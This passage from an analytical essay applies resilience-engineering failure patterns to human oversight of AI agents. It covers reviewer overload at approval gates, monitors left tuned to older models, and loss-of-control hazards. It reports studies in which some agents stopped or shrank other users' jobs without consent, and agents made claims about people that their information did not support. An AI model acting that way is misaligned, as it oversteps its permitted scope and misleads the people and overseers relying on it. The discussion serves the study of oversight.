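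Hindsight makes the choice of label even less reliable. The first officer on Flight 610 kept working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed while the stabilizer was the more urgent problem. His manuals did not mention MCAS, and the aircraft had no working alert for a disagreement between its sensors, but someone who knows the outcome could still call this a failure to revise an assessment. Bergström and colleagues warn that resilience can become another way to blame people after an accident for not having followed the right principles. They quote a study of train breakdowns in the Channel Tunnel that applied a term for the failure of a whole system to tired employees, describing the onboard staff as suffering from "decompensation fatigue".

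Woods and Branlat gave no frequencies, and they chose their cases knowing how each had ended. They also did not report whether two analysts would independently give the same case the same label. In a 2025 review of the field's first twenty years, also titled *Resilience Engineering*, Ivonne Herrera and colleagues found that most work in the field still relies on specific case studies and looks back after the event, although the field advocates foresight. They also found little internal criticism and a heavy reliance on a few prominent researchers, including Woods.

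A direct test would be to give analysts incident reports with the endings removed, including many from incidents that ended well. If the analysts agreed on which pattern, if any, each report showed, and found the patterns more often in the incidents that ended badly, hindsight could not explain the result.

Woods and Branlat answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that a label makes sense only with a stated contrast between perspectives, such as the ladder company's view of the door against the commander's, or one launch against ten years of launches. This makes disagreements easier to locate, since two analysts can see that they have chosen different time spans, but it doesn't settle which time span is right.

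Woods and Branlat also present the patterns as traps to watch for, so overlap between them need not be a defect. A doctor can diagnose heart failure and pneumonia in the same patient, and treat both. On this view, the classification should be judged by its usefulness. Le Coze and Pettersen (2008), in *Is resilience engineering realist or constructivist?*, describe a similar position in the philosophy of science, that one must state a model's purpose before assessing it. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) offers a modest version of the same defense for classifications of automation failures, which may not show engineers how to prevent failures but could help testers identify hazards.

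This defense is reasonable, but the claim that the patterns are useful also needs empirical evidence that commanders who know them notice trouble sooner than equally experienced commanders who don't. The apartment fire can't provide that evidence.

Woods urges researchers to study cases in which people caught the trouble in time, which would help with the selection problem. One such case is the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when another crew faced the same faulty sensor, stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim and landed safely in Jakarta. They had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer before departure, which KNKT thought may have helped them identify the fault. But their report after landing left out both the stall warning and the switches they had used, so the next crew did not learn of them. Woods and Cook, in *Incidents*, call such events ambiguous.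 The flight shows resilience, because the crew coped, but also brittleness, because a single bad sensor had left them struggling to control the aircraft.

### Whether the protective skills yield predictions

Woods pairs the three patterns with the skills of anticipation, synchronization and proactive learning. These pairings are circular if an investigator infers the missing skill from the failure. To test them, researchers would have to measure the skills before trouble starts and then see which failures follow.

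If the pairings are right, training in synchronization should reduce conflicts between units more than it reduces exhaustion, and training in anticipation should do the reverse. If every kind of training reduced all three failures equally, distinguishing them would add little to the observation that well-run organizations fail less often.

Anticipation is probably the easiest to measure. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing remaining capacity with current and upcoming demands. Researchers could ask emergency department staff each morning when they expect to run out of beds, then compare the forecast with what happens. Departments that forecast well should call for help earlier and run out of beds less often, even when they have no more beds than the others.

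Synchronization could be tested by comparing hospitals that face similar surges of patients. Stephens and colleagues leave open whether sudden demand pushes units toward defensive behavior, and suggest that agreements made in advance might counter it. If the agreements work, units in hospitals that have them should refuse fewer transfers and reserve fewer beds before anyone needs them.

Proactive learning is harder to score because an organization that revises its methods after every unusual result would also do badly. A fair measure would count needless changes as well as late ones.

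In *A Critical Analysis of the Concept of Resilience Skills*, Viktorelius (2023) objects that resilience engineers separate thinking from acting when they describe skills. If he is right, a questionnaire would be a poor way to measure these skills, and researchers would have to watch people at work or in a realistic simulator.

Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, proposed an alternative to Woods's list with four abilities: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Herrera and colleagues point out that he based them on pragmatic reasoning rather than data, and he later suggested adding others, including communication. The original four do not include synchronization. It would be evidence for treating synchronization as a separate skill if hospitals that score well on all four still fail because their units work against one another, while hospitals that also synchronize well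 do not.

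## What the patterns imply for human oversight of AI

Woods and Branlat's 2011 chapter discusses automation such as autopilots, not modern AI. Woods has since applied some of the same ideas to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a step toward a goal, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to plan the next step. Matching each of the three patterns to such agents is an inference from his work.

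### Woods on misbehaving agents

In slides for a talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that more capable agents will have larger effects when they do. He traces the danger to literal-mindedness, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950.

Woods's evidence comes mostly from aviation. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered the crews. Two of the findings Woods lists closely resemble decompensation. When one automated system compensates for the misbehavior of another, it can put the aircraft in an unusual state that makes recovery even harder for the crew. And when crews struggle to reconfigure the automation, transfers of control can be late and bumpy. Other findings are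 closer to working at cross-purposes. Automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to fix a problem, and hidden connections between them can make supposedly independent backups fail together.

These findings come from eighteen selected events, so they show what automation can do, but not how often it does so or whether language models fail in the same ways. Still, one of the study's themes is that people need to see new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. This applies directly to AI companies, which use AI models to monitor other AI models.

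Woods himself also extends one remedy to AI, recommending that designers track capacity for maneuver and adapt before saturation. He says this reduces brittleness "in all agents at all scales". The demonstrations he cites are from flight decks and large digital services, so the benefit for language-model agents is still a prediction.

### When the reviewer is overloaded

The usual safeguard for an AI agent is an approval gate, which pauses a risky action until a person approves or rejects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

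In Woods and Branlat's terms, a reviewer who must approve an AI agent's actions before they take effect is a base controller, because the reviewer directly counteracts the agent's bad actions. When the agent proposes more actions, the reviewer can keep up by checking each one less carefully. A manager who watches only the finished work sees nothing wrong until a harmful action gets through.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the same process, which they call "oversight saturation." They warn that it can be under way long before any particular failure. They advise organizations to cap each reviewer's load, and to slow the agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds the cap. They also suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval, how long reviewers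 spend on each one, and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

Some of these measures could mislead a manager. A turned control wheel shows that an autopilot is making a large correction, but a reviewer who has stopped reading clears the queue faster and looks less busy. Planting known errors in the queue is a better test. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 in January and 9 of 20 in June, they are checking less well, even if the queue is short.

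Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what a tiring reviewer does to safety. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews, then becomes less reliable:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action and ℓ is the number of reviews so far. If C is 25, that chance falls to one half by the 50th review and is one fifth from the 65th onward. An automated guard scored 125 coding actions for risk and sent those that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest setting.

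| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, sending every request to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. But Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The result also depends on the order of the queue. Even an exhausted reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, while any that the guard passes without review go ahead. Sending a harmless request for review therefore reduces safety only if it tires the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer took requests from highest to lowest risk score, sending everything would never be less safe than sending only some. A company could order requests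 this way for a batch of finished code changes, but not for an agent that needs an answer before its next step.

Reviewers may also lose ability over months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, draws on other people's studies to argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. In one of those studies, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding steps that slow them down and make them think.

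Fatigue and lost skill both lower the maximum in the remaining-capacity formula, though rest can reverse only the fatigue. A gauge that a company calibrated with fresh, practiced reviewers would therefore read too high once those reviewers were tired or out of practice.

Having an AI explain itself may not help people review its work. Woods reports a study in which AI help had both good and bad effects as problem difficulty varied, and explanations did not improve joint performance. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) suggests a possible reason. A reviewer who reads an agent's rationale alongside its code tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of evaluating the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could make this mistake, so reducing the workload would not eliminate it.

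There is little direct evidence on reviewers at work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. None of these sources reports measurements of a human reviewer going through both phases of decompensation, steady results and then collapse.

### Teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams of nine agents with a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000.

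It could not meet both the safety goal and the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27, but the budget covered only 14.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So an overseer can't judge a team from tests of a single agent or from a team's record on a different task.

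Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. On the recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

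The AI model that read the transcripts and recorded the behaviors also had access to each run's outcome. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but hindsight may still have made the link look stronger than it was.

The study is only a partial example of working at cross-purposes. Each coder focused on its own module and the shared goal of safety suffered, but no coder had a goal that conflicted with another's. The teams' programs also saved money by treating fewer patients. "Less safe" here means that the teams balanced safety against cost differently from the single agent, whose choice the researchers used as the standard.

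Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the project manager with a safety lead, a coder who had the authority to change any module.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a situation closer to Woods and Branlat's commons, in which each agent served a different user and the users had to share something scarce. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table shows three of the settings for two Anthropic models. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a percentage of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone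 they displaced.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The commons model predicts that agents will take too much of a shared resource. Something like this happened with the computing budget, where larger teams lost value by using it on jobs they never finished. But many agents did nothing while their own users waited, which the model does not account for. With four users, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents took some action, and with sixteen users only 10 percent did.

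Agents running some models from other companies stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. As with the emergency patients in ward hallways, an act that looked hostile to one party did not necessarily harm the system as a whole.

The fourth setting gives the clearest example of failed synchronization. Agents acting for several people arranged a shared food order or booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order was sent this request in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but had it in view when it acted in only 47 to 67 percent.

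Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed runs. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73 percent of reruns, compared with 46 percent when nothing was changed. Putting one agent in charge of checkout raised the rate only to 47 percent.

The clinic case is weaker evidence for working at cross-purposes. New instructions, mainly a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 percent, well above that of the coordinator, which was still using its original instructions. Much of the team's earlier shortfall seems to have come from each agent's reluctance to displace a routine appointment, which is a fault in individual agents rather than a conflict between them.

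### Safeguards built for an earlier model

A company can get stuck in outdated behavior by keeping safeguards it designed for a less capable model. Carlucci and colleagues list this as a hazard in their analysis of how an AI company could lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

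Carlucci and colleagues describe how oversight can weaken suddenly or gradually. When a company installs a new model, the agents' behavior changes overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Over months, staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. The same pressures weaken every safeguard at once, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this drift happens at any company.

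When a new model is introduced, the company overseeing it knows the date on which conditions changed, which NASA's managers did not know. The company can rerun its safety tests that day instead of waiting for evidence to build up.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, while matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. Relaxing approval spares reviewers routine work, but it can also repeat NASA's mistake of treating every safe landing as proof that foam strikes on the shuttle were harmless.

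If an agent completes 300 similar, independent tasks without a serious error, its error rate is probably below 1 percent. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate just under 1 percent could still mean almost 100 serious errors daily. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle harder tasks, or how the model that replaces it would perform.

### What a hazard analysis finds without the patterns

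Carlucci and colleagues did not use the three patterns, so their results give some idea of what the patterns add. The comparison is not fully independent, because two of their methods come from Leveson and Hollnagel, who edited the 2006 *Resilience Engineering* with Woods. Analysts use Leveson's method, STPA, to look for ways a controller's action or inaction could be unsafe, and Hollnagel's, FRAM, to look for ways ordinary variations in work could combine to cause harm.

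One resulting constraint is that oversight must detect and stop a harmful action faster than the AI can carry it out. If oversight falls behind, the company must slow the AI or hold back its output until reviewers catch up. The analysis also includes diffusion of responsibility and the tendency to stop reacting to warning signs that have so far proved harmless. Together, these points cover much of what the three patterns describe.

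Decompensation is another reason to act before oversight falls behind. Suppose reviewers can properly check 100 code changes a day, and agents produce 60 a day, with that number growing by 5 each week. The reviewers will reach their limit in week 8. If hiring and training another reviewer takes six weeks, the company has to start by week 2, when its reviewers could still check 30 more changes a day. A rule that slows the agents once review lags would have no effect until after week 8.

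But a company can slow its agents almost at once, while a crew can't pause the ice building up on a wing. Early warning matters most when a remedy takes time or when a company would be reluctant to slow its agents down.

The hazard analysis also shows that the patterns leave out who has the authority to act. A supervisor who notices saturation is little help without the authority to order a slowdown. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues combined, a named executive team can approve temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody is named as responsible for pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls. The companies may have such a person internally.

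### What would count as effort for an AI agent

Overseers can judge how much capacity a system has left only if they know its limit and can measure how hard it is working. The control wheel on Flight 006 showed both, but an AI agent has no obvious equivalent.

One candidate is its budget. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists resource exhaustion as something researchers can measure in long-running agents, and suggests recording which resource runs out first. Suppose an agent may use two hours and a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. After one hour and 800,000 tokens, it has half its time left but only a fifth of its tokens. If we take the lowest value, as Eraslan and colleagues did with actuators, the agent's remaining capacity is 0.2.

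This gauge would catch an agent that keeps retrying a failed repair. It would probably miss one that makes something up, because an invented claim need not take more tokens than a true one. MCAS, too, was wrong without any sign of strain. When Paliskara and colleagues studied shared orders and bookings, agents made claims about people that their information did not support in 58 percent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5 runs, as judged by Opus 5 itself. Asking the agent how sure it is would not solve the problem, because language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues note.

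Another option is to measure how much human help the agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the second 29.6 percent. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is 392 reviews for the first and 296 for the second, so a staff that can do 300 careful reviews a day could support only the second.

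This treats the agent and its reviewers as one system with a limit that a manager can estimate. But the percentages come from tests on particular tasks, so the manager would have to remeasure them whenever the model or the work changed.
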